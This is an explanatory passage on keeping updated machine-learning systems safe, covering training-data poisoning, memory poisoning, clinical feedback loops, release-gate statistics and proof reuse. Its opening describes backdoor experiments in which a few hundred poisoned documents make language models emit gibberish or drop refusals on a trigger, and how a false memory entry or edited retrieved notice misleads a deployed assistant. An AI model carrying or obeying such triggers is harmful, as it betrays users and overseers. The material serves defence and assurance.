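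The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

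The researchers measured the effect by giving the finished models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the output, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

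Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

The experiments leave some large gaps. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviour might need more than 250 poisoned documents, and that figure may not apply to image classifiers. But the result is a good reason not to accept "99.99% of our data is clean"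 as evidence in a safety case.

### Corrupted memory in a frozen model

A system can pick up bad data without any training. Suppose the shuttles' language model keeps notes from earlier conversations. A passenger tells it that the hospital stop has moved to Mill Lane, and it saves the claim. It then directs later passengers to Mill Lane when they ask for the hospital, even though its weights and standing prompt still match their signed hashes. Someone could cause the same error by editing a travel notice that the model retrieves before it answers.

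Corrupted memory takes effect at once, and a single entry may be enough to change the system's behaviour. It is usually easier to undo than poisoned training, because the operator can delete an entry but would normally have to retrain the model to remove the influence of a training example. Deleting the false entry is not enough if the model has already used it to write others. The operator would then need a log of who or what caused each entry, and a clean copy of the memory to restore.

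Signing the memory at release doesn't help if it changes every day, but the operator can restrict who may write to it. The operator could keep one passenger's notes out of other passengers' sessions and let only the operations team edit the list of stops. The operator could also run its daily test requests twice, once with the live memory and once with the clean copy. If the answers differ by more than they normally vary, the memory is the first thing to check. These restrictions make the system less useful, since a passenger who correctly reports a closed stop can no longer help the next passenger.

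### Feedback without an attacker

A clinical model that works well can spoil the records its developers will use to train the next version. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When it raises an alarm, doctors may give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops. The records then show a patient who looked very ill and came to no harm.

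Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients a year show a worrying pattern, and that 80 of them would develop low blood pressure without early treatment. The program learned this from one year of records before release. It raises an alarm when the risk is 50% or more, and its alarm prompts early treatment that cuts the 80 cases to 40. If the developers retrain it on the latest year alone, it learns a risk of 40% and stops raising the alarm for these patients. The next year 80 of them develop low blood pressure, and retraining on that year's records brings the alarm back.

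Keeping all the old records only delays the problem. After *n* years of alarms, the learned risk is

(80 + 40*n*) / (100 + 100*n*),

which is 60% after one year, 50% after three and 48% after four, when the alarm disappears. Each version has learned accurately from its records. Its developers have mistaken the risk to treated patients for the risk to untreated ones.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this effect using data from 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. To simulate use, they changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if a correct warning had saved the patient. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

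When only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining reduced the model's specificity, the proportion of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms per 1,000 survivors would therefore rise from 560 to 730. Part of the fall in specificity may come from another assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe were then neglected and died. Their records look low-risk, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold to flag more patients like them.

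In the peer-reviewed version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built from the records of a hospital already using a model that predicted kidney injury. These results come from simulations of yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a warning or how often that will help.

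Feedback can also make a model raise too many alarms. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor believes it and offers palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. In the paper's simulation with intensive-care data, false positives kept rising with each update when doctors trusted the model completely. The effect was considerably smaller when doctors were more sceptical.

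Throughout this decline, a popular measure of accuracy called AUC stayed about the same. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who dies than to a random one who survives. A model that raises everyone's score can therefore keep its AUC while raising false alarms for far more survivors. Adam and colleagues also found that a model updated every year did much better than one never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. A hospital therefore has to know whether its predictions are changing outcomes before deciding whether to retrain.

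Accuracy figures alone can't show whether a model is causing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm without any fall in its measured performance, and that a fall may even be a sign that the model is helping patients. The problem has already come up outside simulations. Scottish family doctors can see a score called SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that this could make the next version harder to develop.

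Retraining doesn't always go wrong in this way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on factors that affect outcomes independently of the model, even if the model's influence is stronger. The proofs depend on suitably normalising or regularising the model (restricting how it fits the data), and a hospital would have to show that its case meets the conditions.

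### Defences, and what they cost

If provenance records cover each training example, an operator that later finds a bad source can remove its examples and retrain. For clinical models, Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a prediction was used, which means extra work for staff or changes to the records system. Neither a provenance record nor a signature shows that the data is sound, and the same is true for a model file.

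Even a good record of treatment doesn't fully repair the data. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a marker for patients whose care the model had influenced, and tried leaving those patients out, but neither fully restored the retrained model's specificity. One possible reason, as in the sepsis example, is that if doctors treat everyone with the worrying pattern, leaving out the treated patients removes everyone who could show how dangerous the pattern is.

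The operator can quarantine new data by holding it for a while before training on it. During that time, staff can look for odd clusters, such as 69 people at one kerb who never cross, and train trial versions with and without a suspicious batch to see what difference it makes. However, a week's quarantine would mean the shuttles learned about new roadworks a week late. People also can't read everything. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, reviewers who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one.

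The operator can also limit how much any one source contributes. If a single afternoon could supply at most 5% of the weight in the kerb estimate, the teenagers could lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%. This works for an average because each source's influence is proportional to its share. It is much less effective against a backdoor, as the 0.00016% result shows. An attacker with many accounts can also get around the limit by posing as many sources. Limits can discard useful data too. A stop outside a rehabilitation centre may supply most of the images of people using walking frames, and many of those would be lost.

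Limiting the updates can also help. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) recommends waiting for a warm-up period before a clinical model starts adapting, pulling each update towards the previous values, and updating less often. These limits also slow the model's response to genuine changes in its patients.

Developers can use data that the deployed system has never influenced as a fixed reference. The shuttle developers could keep labelled scenes from before release in storage that the learning system can't write to, and test every new version on them. Keeping the original data in the training set also slowed the rise in false positives in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. But reference data become outdated as streets and treatments change, and testing on them won't reveal a backdoor unless they contain its trigger. A hospital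 could get fresh reference data by withholding alarms from some randomly chosen patients, but this would be hard to defend if the alarms save lives.

A certified bound gives a mathematical guarantee about how much a given number of poisoned examples can do. In a method called deep partition aggregation, developers use a hash of each image to assign it to one of, say, 50 groups, train a separate classifier on each group, and let the 50 classifiers vote. One added image can affect only one classifier. If 41 classifiers vote "person" and nine vote "clear", an attacker who adds *r* images can't change the result as long as

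41 − *r* > 9 + *r*,

which holds for up to 15 images. The guarantee applies to this one input, and inputs with closer votes have weaker guarantees or none. It also says only that the answer would stay the same, not that the answer is correct.

With 100,000 training images, each of the 50 classifiers learns from only 2,000, so each will probably be less accurate. The shuttle must also run all 50 on every frame. To withstand 250 added images, the developers would need at least 501 classifiers that all agreed, each trained on about 200 images. The method is therefore more practical against a few bad examples than against a determined attacker. Other methods provably keep the parameters within a safe region whatever the training data, and limits on the vehicle's actions can contain some of the harm if the other defences fail.

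### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act deals with feedback and poisoning separately. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures to mitigate any such feedback loop. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

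The article doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a system should withstand or prescribe any of the defences above, so providers have to justify their own choices. It doesn't name stored memory or retrieved documents, though the general duty to resist tampering should cover them. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to vehicle law, so Article 15 matters more for the sepsis program than for the shuttles. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, those in Article 15 do not apply yet.

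The Act's wording on feedback fits online learning best. A hospital model that stays frozen between yearly retrainings faces the same feedback loop, but it is less clear that such a model "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. Its developers would be wise to assume it does, since the sepsis program lost its alarm through yearly retraining alone.

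## Statistical tests before an update is released

Poisoned data, a feedback loop or ordinary retraining can make a component worse. Even an operator who doesn't know the cause can compare the new version with the old one before installing it. A release gate is a set of tests that every candidate version must pass before it is installed. It needs a fixed list of situations, a minimum performance in each, and a comparison with the previous version. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests a minimum for each situation, which covers the first two requirements. The comparison detects a candidate that meets every minimum but performs worse than the previous version.

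Each situation becomes a slice, such as night scenes or images from one make of scanner. For every slice *s*, the gate requires

U(*eₛ*) ≤ *Lₛ* and U(*eₛ* − *bₛ*) ≤ *mₛ*.

Here *eₛ* and *bₛ* are the error rates of the candidate and the baseline, *Lₛ* is the highest error rate the operator will accept, and *mₛ* is the largest increase in error rate over the baseline that it will accept. U is an upper confidence bound, the highest value that is plausible given the test results. Because the test uses this bound instead of the measured rate, a slice fails if it has too few images to show that the candidate meets the limits.

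Suppose a candidate may miss at most 5% of people on the ground, and the test must show this with 95% confidence. On 100 images, the candidate can miss only one person, because two misses would leave a true miss rate of 6% plausible. A candidate with a true miss rate of 3% would fail this test four times in five, even though it is within the limit. On 1,000 images, a candidate can miss up to 38 people, and one with a true miss rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time.

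The developers should fix the slices and limits before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose slices that hide the failures. Adding slices also makes a sound candidate more likely to be rejected. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent slices, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a gate of this kind, which keeps the old model if the candidate fails any slice. In one case, further training on all 718 training examples raised average accuracy, but the gate rejected every version proposed for release. Keeping the old model is safe if it is still good enough, but this case cannot show whether the gate would ever accept a real improvement.

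### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained two copies of the same large image classifier on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would create new errors on 5.2% of images without changing the overall accuracy.

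When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate network, about 3% of images were still negative flips, meaning that the old network classified them correctly and the new one didn't. They point out that new mistakes can break software that processes the model's output, and that companies therefore update trained models only occasionally.

Developers can train a candidate to make fewer of these mistakes. In ordinary distillation, training pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, which also teaches it the old errors. Yan and colleagues instead used focal distillation, which adds this penalty for each training image:

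penalty = (*α* + *βc*) × *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the two models' output scores, *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* and *β* are weights the developers choose. A large *β* keeps the new model close to the old one mainly where the old one was right. The results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were:

| Method | Old error | New error | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
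|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Groups of networks, old and new | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. Averaging a group of networks worked better, but a shuttle would have to run about 15 times as many parameters on every frame. A simpler method, giving extra weight in training to images the old model got right, raised the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs.

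*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security by also addressing robustness negative flips, where an update loses the old model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Work on training methods continued in late 2025 with *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*.

People who work with a model also learn where it fails. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), participants decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendations and gradually learned when to trust it. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the team perform worse, because it introduced errors where people had come to trust the system. The paper measures an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Ordinary retraining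 on three high-stakes prediction tasks produced updates that were not compatible in this sense. For a shuttle attendant who has learned that the vehicle always stops for wheelchairs, a negative flip on a wheelchair is worse than an error the attendant already expects.

### How many images the comparison needs

Suppose the shuttle candidate corrects the baseline's error on 0.6% of images and introduces a new error on 0.4%. Total error falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. To find out how many images the operator needs to confirm this, give each test image a score of +1 if the candidate corrects an error, −1 if it introduces one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is

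*d* = 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002.

The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average, or 0.010 − 0.002² = 0.009996. Over *N* independent images, the standard error of the average is therefore √(0.009996/*N*).

The operator tests at one-sided 5% significance, so that a candidate no better than the baseline has at most a 5% chance of passing. This means that the measured average must exceed 1.645 standard errors. The operator also wants 80% power, meaning that a candidate as good as this one should pass 80% of the time, which adds another 0.842 standard errors. Setting the true average equal to the sum gives

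0.002 = 2.487 × √(0.009996/*N*), so *N* ≈ 15,500.

The two versions will differ on about 155 of these images. The operator should expect about 93 corrections and 62 new errors, and the candidate passes if at least 88 of the 155 are corrections. This comparison is McNemar's test, from a 1947 paper.

The operator could instead test each version on a separate set of images. The variance is then *p*(1 − *p*) for each version, where *p* is its error rate, and the two variances add up:

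*N* = 2.487² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.982) / 0.002² ≈ 57,600 per version.

The paired test needs far fewer images because both versions process the same difficult scenes. With separate sets, one version may do worse only because its set contained more foggy images.

The number of flips also determines how convincing an improvement is. All three of these candidates make 20 fewer errors than the baseline on 10,000 images:

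| Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 180 | 1.0 |

The last candidate falls short of the required 1.645, so its gain could easily be due to chance. Training for fewer negative flips makes an improvement easier to confirm. If the candidate corrected 0.3% of images and got wrong only another 0.1% that had been right, the gain would still be 0.2 points, but the test would need only about 6,200 images.

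A slice usually calls for a different test, because the operator wants to know that the candidate is not much worse there, whether or not it is better. Suppose the two versions are equally good at detecting people on the ground and disagree on 4% of those images. To rule out a loss of one percentage point with the same significance and power, the operator needs

*N* = 2.487² × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 2,500

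images of people on the ground. With the 100 images it has, it could reliably rule out only a loss of about five points.

### Labels only where the versions disagree

When both versions give the same answer for an image, its score is 0 whether they are both right or both wrong, so nobody needs to know the correct answer for that image. The shuttle classifier has only two possible answers, so when the versions disagree, exactly one is right and a person has to say which.

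| Test design | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same images, label only disagreements | 15,500 | 155 |
| Same images, label everything | 15,500 | 15,500 |
| Separate images for each version | 115,200 | 115,200 |

The 155 labels show which version is better, but not how good either one is. If both versions miss the same person on the ground, they agree, so nobody looks at the image. The operator still needs fully labelled images to check that each slice meets its minimum.

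*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this observation into a release test. Both models process unlabelled data from service, and the method tracks how often they disagree. If they disagree on less than 1% of cases, the candidate's error rate cannot be more than one percentage point higher, so an operator that tolerates a one-point loss can approve the update without labelling anything. Otherwise, the method picks disagreements at random for people to label, gives more weight to those that were less likely to be picked, and maintains a range of plausible values for how much higher the candidate's error rate is. The candidate passes when the whole range is below the tolerance. If the whole range is above zero, the method raises an alarm that the candidate is worse.

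The range is designed to stay valid however often the engineers check it. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if they check every evening and stop at the first good result, because each check gives a poor update another chance to pass by luck.

Balachandran tried the method on 785 pairs of models, using data with known answers. With a one-point tolerance, it certified 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. Harmless updates that disagreed more often with the old model needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical method labelled every case. The method raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs where the update was at least two points worse, and in none of the 2,406 runs where it was no worse. One harmful update compressed the model's final layer in a way that typically lowered accuracy by 14 points, though an engineer might assume it to be as safe as rounding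 the weights.

The guarantee holds only if the choice of which cases to label doesn't depend on how they turned out, so the operator can't fill the sample with images that passengers complained about. The data must also stay reasonably stable. When Balachandran made the data drift, the range missed the true average difference in 6.4% of runs under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 5%. Restarting the calculation at regular intervals largely fixed this. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its guarantees cover only models whose answers can be marked right or wrong, so they don't apply to a program that drafts clinical notes.

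For the shuttles, approval without labels has a dangerous gap. People on the ground appear in 1% of the images, and the baseline detects them in 95% of those. A candidate that missed all of these detections but otherwise agreed with the baseline would disagree with it on only 0.95% of images. Given enough unlabelled images, that candidate could be certified at a one-point tolerance before anyone had looked at any of them.

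Balachandran gives a separate verdict for each slice, and in one set of trials these verdicts caught 89% of the losses deliberately introduced into particular slices. But the operator has to know which unlabelled images belong to each slice. The camera's clock can identify night scenes. Finding people on the ground is much harder, because the candidate may be failing at that same task. The operator would need another sensor, staged scenes or human reviewers.

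### What no failures can prove

Suppose the candidate detects everyone in *n* independent images of people on the ground. Its true miss rate *p* might still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 images shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%.

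If each of the 200 shuttles encounters one person on the ground per month, the fleet has 2,400 encounters a year. A miss rate of 3% would mean 72 misses a year. To be 95% confident of fewer than one miss in four years, the operator needs to show a miss rate of no more than about 0.01%, which requires 30,000 images without a miss. If there is a single miss in *n* images, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the operator would need about 47,000 images for the same claim.

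Such images make up 1% of the shuttle test set, and at that rate the operator would have to search three million images from ordinary driving to collect 30,000. The images also have to be independent, and successive frames of the same person are not. If 30,000 frames show only 300 different people, the evidence is closer to 300 trials, and the bound is about 1%. The operator can stage scenes with dummies to get more variety, but has to argue that the staged scenes resemble real ones.

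These numbers apply to every new version, since a perfect score for version 11 is little evidence about retrained weights. Few operators could afford 30,000 fresh images for each release, so most have to rely partly on other protection, such as formal proofs for limited sets of inputs, a monitor that can stop the vehicle, and evidence from use. Reusing the same 30,000 images for every version would be cheapest, but it weakens the evidence in another way.

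### Choosing and judging with the same images

Suppose the developers train 20 candidates, all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and each disagrees with it on 1% of images. On 10,000 test images, chance will make each candidate look better or worse by about 0.1 percentage points. If the differences are independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear to be 0.19 points better than the baseline. This spurious gain is almost as large as the 0.2-point gain the operator was hoping for. If the developers apply the 5% significance test to each candidate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

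This is selection bias, in which the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The 5% limit assumes the developers chose the candidate before looking at the test results. The same bias builds up when developers keep retraining a model and testing it on the same images, as the X-ray company could with its 150 images from portable machines.

The simple remedy is to choose the candidate with one set of images and test it once on another. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes test data, which the development team uses, from verification data, which people independent of that team may use for assurance. Its definition allows the two sets to overlap, but they should not overlap for a release decision, because the shared images would carry the developers' selection bias into the final test.

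This remedy takes less labelling if the shuttle operator labels only the images on which the old and new versions disagree. It could then draw 15,500 fresh images for every release and label about 155 of them. This doesn't work for rare slices with absolute minimums, because images are scarce and every one needs a label.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to use the same held-out test data many times. Developers never see the test images or their individual results. They submit a question, such as the accuracy of a new candidate, to a program that calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the training data, which tells the developers nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out answer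 with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. In a demonstration with random labels, an ordinary holdout made the chosen classifiers look better than chance, while the reusable one correctly showed that they were not.

The noise is a drawback for a safety test. It matters little for an average over 15,500 images, but on a subset of 100 it could easily hide the difference between one miss and three. Developers also can't inspect the failures, from which they often learn what to fix.

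### BRIDGE, an acceptance gate from October 2026

Many teams have no spare labelled data at all. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a gate that works with the labels a team already has. It makes each decision in five steps:

1. Fit the basic models on one part of the data, usually 630 records, and divide another 1,800 into three equal groups.
2. Choose the best of 173 possible updates using two of the groups, and score it on the third. Do this three times, so that each group serves once as the judge.
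3. Combine the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times, to see how much the gain could vary by chance.
4. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.
5. If the gate accepts, choose again using all 1,800 records and install the result.

The update installed in the last step may differ from the ones tested at the gate, so the 95% in the fourth step is a decision rule, not a guarantee about the installed version. To measure how well the rule worked, Sunaryono set aside further records only for scoring and compared it with a naive rule that accepts any gain on the data used to choose the update. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it tied with or did worse than the old model on the scoring records.

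| | 11 new datasets | 12 clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| Naive rule: updates accepted | 1,064 | 2,266 |
| Naive rule: false improvements | 203 (19.1%) | 453 (20.0%) |
| BRIDGE: updates accepted | 284 | 1,199 |
| BRIDGE: false improvements | 3 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Real improvements BRIDGE rejected | 580 of 861 (67%) | 614 of 1,813 (34%) |

BRIDGE blocked nearly all the false improvements, but on the new datasets it also rejected two thirds of the real ones. Some of those were too small to matter. Among updates that gained more than half a point, it still accepted only 42% of those the naive rule accepted on the new datasets, and 80% on the clinical tasks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of keeping the old model. A hospital whose current program works well can wait for stronger evidence, but an operator trying to correct a dangerous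 flaw may not be able to.

The half-point margin would also rule out the shuttle candidate if the gate measured plain accuracy. The candidate's true gain is only 0.2 points, so it could not reliably pass however many images the operator collected. A team that adopts the method should set the margin to suit its own error rate.

Other careful rules did about as well as BRIDGE. An older statistical test, adjusted so that it also used separate parts of the data for choosing and judging updates, accepted 341 real improvements and eight false ones on the new datasets, compared with 281 and three for BRIDGE. The difference in their false-improvement rates was not statistically significant. A rule that simply reserved a third of the 1,800 records for the final test had a false-improvement rate of 1.3%, but accepted only 153 updates. In Sunaryono's own breakdown, adding just the resampling step to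 the naive rule reduced false improvements on the new datasets more than adding either the rotation of groups or the margin did.

The zero in the table for the clinical tasks needs to be read with caution. It came from a second run, after a first run with a different measure failed its own pass criterion. The 12 tasks come from only six sources, and all 453 false improvements under the naive rule came from two health surveys. When Sunaryono treated the source as the unit of comparison, the reduction in false improvements was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17).

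The measure in the second run weighted one correctly flagged patient the same as four false alarms, which implies acting when a patient's risk reaches 20%. The old models raised an alarm only at 50%, so lowering that threshold was an easy way to score better. The accepted updates increased the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and a clinic might not have enough staff to follow them all up.

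*BRIDGE* is a preprint by a single author, Sunaryono, who wrote down the plan for each run beforehand and stored a hash of it. Sunaryono did not lodge the plans with an outside registry, so readers have to rely on the author's own records for the order of events. All the tests used tabular data or images already converted into tables, and none used a deep network that reads raw images. BRIDGE also evaluates each update separately, and Sunaryono leaves a limit on errors over a series of updates to future work.

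### Ten small losses in a row

Almost any test of whether a candidate is "no worse" has to allow some loss, because a finite number of images can't show that the loss is exactly zero. If two equally good versions disagree on 1% of images, ruling out a loss of 0.5 points takes about 2,500 images, and ruling out a loss of 0.1 points takes about 62,000. Operators therefore have a reason to allow a larger loss.

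Suppose the shuttle operator allows each version to be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before. After ten approvals the error rate could be

2.0% + 10 × 0.5% = 7.0%.

Every approval followed the rule, yet the fleet now makes three and a half times as many errors. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last and still count as "not inferior". Ten losses of the full half point would be unlikely, since developers are trying to improve the classifier. But selection bias makes poor candidates look better than they are, and the rule doesn't require later versions to make up earlier losses.

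If the operator also compares each candidate with the original version, allowing the same 0.5 points, the error rate can't go above 2.5% as long as the test results are correct. Comparing only with the original isn't enough, because if version 15 had reduced the error rate to 1.0%, version 16 could raise it to 2.5% and still pass. The operator therefore needs both comparisons, as in the FDA's change control plans.

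Keeping the original version and testing each candidate against it takes far fewer images than tightening the allowance for each update. To limit the total loss over ten updates to 0.5 points using only comparisons with the previous version, the operator would have to rule out a loss of 0.05 points each time, which takes about 250,000 images. The original will disagree with the candidate more often than the previous version does, but even at 5% disagreement, ruling out a loss of 0.5 points against the original takes only about 12,400 images.

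The risk of a wrong approval also grows with the number of candidates tested. If ten candidates are each just bad enough that the gate should reject them, and each has a 5% chance of being approved, the chance that at least one is approved is 40%. *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) treats the whole series of approvals as one statistical problem. Its policies start with an allowance for error and use part of it on each decision. Some use alpha-investing, which restores part of the allowance after a good outcome. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies without such control. The controlled policies limited it and still approved most of the useful changes, though the simulations assumed that the population and data source stayed the same.

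Balachandran uses a simpler error budget that can cover any number of updates. Each update's permitted chance of a wrong verdict is inversely proportional to the square of its position in the series. If the total is 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. Later tests need more labels, but the number grows slowly.

Balachandran's claim that this rules out bio-creep is true only in a limited sense. The budget limits the chance that any certificate in the series is false, but even a true certificate allows an update to perform worse than the current version by up to the tolerance. Ten updates with true certificates and a tolerance of 0.5 points could therefore add up to the same five-point loss as before, so the operator still has to test each candidate against the original version.

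The original can also become too low a standard. If the town replaces its street lighting and version 11 now misclassifies 4% of images instead of 2%, a candidate with an error rate of 4.5% is still within half a point of version 11. Only the fixed minimum for each slice would stop that candidate, and only if the operator has added images taken under the new lights.

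## Proving that an updated network still meets its requirements

Release tests only sample a network's behaviour, so even a perfect score leaves some chance of failure on an image nobody tried. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region. It establishes a claim of this form:

for every input *x* in the region *D*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in the safe set *S*.

Here *f* is the network, and the developers choose *D* and *S*. For the shuttle classifier, *D* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a person by at most 1% of the brightness range at each pixel, which is far more images than anyone could test. *S* might contain every output that scores "person" above "clear".

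A proof about one version of a network does not apply to the next, because the weights are different. Proving the requirements again from scratch can be slow, since in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid a full new proof after each update.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Each neuron in the networks discussed here multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

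Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use a small example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both lie between −1 and 1. Three neurons feed a fourth:

*n*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂)

*n*₂ = ReLU(−2*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*n*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*n*₄ = ReLU(2*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ − *n*₃)

| Neuron | Lowest total | Highest total | Bounds after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*₁ | −1 − 2 = −3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 to 3 |
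| *n*₂ | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 to 3 |
| *n*₃ | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 to 2 |
| *n*₄ | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 6 + 6 − 0 = 12 | 0 to 12 |

The upper bound of 12 is sound, meaning *n*₄ can never exceed it, but it is loose because the true maximum is 6. *n*₁ reaches 3 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, while *n*₂ reaches 3 only when *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and adds both maximums. If the safety limit were 10, this method would fail to prove that *n*₄ stays below it, even though it does.

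A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. It assumes in one case that a neuron's total is negative, so the output is zero, and in the other that the total is zero or more, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the requirement. This method is called branch and bound, and *k* uncertain neurons can produce up to 2*ᵏ* cases.

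### Reusing the old proof

Cheng and Yan propose storing each layer's bounds from the old proof. After retraining, the verifier passes each layer's stored bounds through the next layer's new weights and checks that the results fit inside the next layer's stored bounds. If every check succeeds, the old conclusion still holds. The checks can run in parallel because each uses only stored bounds and one layer's weights.

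Suppose retraining raises the weight between *n*₁ and *n*₄ from 2 to 2.1. The stored bounds now allow *n*₄ to reach 2.1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12.3, which is above 12, so the check fails. The verifier can then check both layers together with an exact method that accounts for the shared inputs. The true maximum is still 6, so *n*₄ stays within its stored bounds and later layers need no new proof. If the exact check had failed too, the verifier could have widened the bounds for *n*₄ and recalculated the bounds for later layers until they fitted within the stored ones. If they never fitted, the developers would have to verify the whole network.

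Stored bounds also help when the network stays the same but must handle new inputs. When Cheng and Yan raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4 for *n*₄, but the exact maximum is 6.2, which is within the stored bound, so the old proof covers the wider range. Another method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input, and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 2, so outputs that used to lie between 1 and 8 are now guaranteed to lie between −1 and 10.

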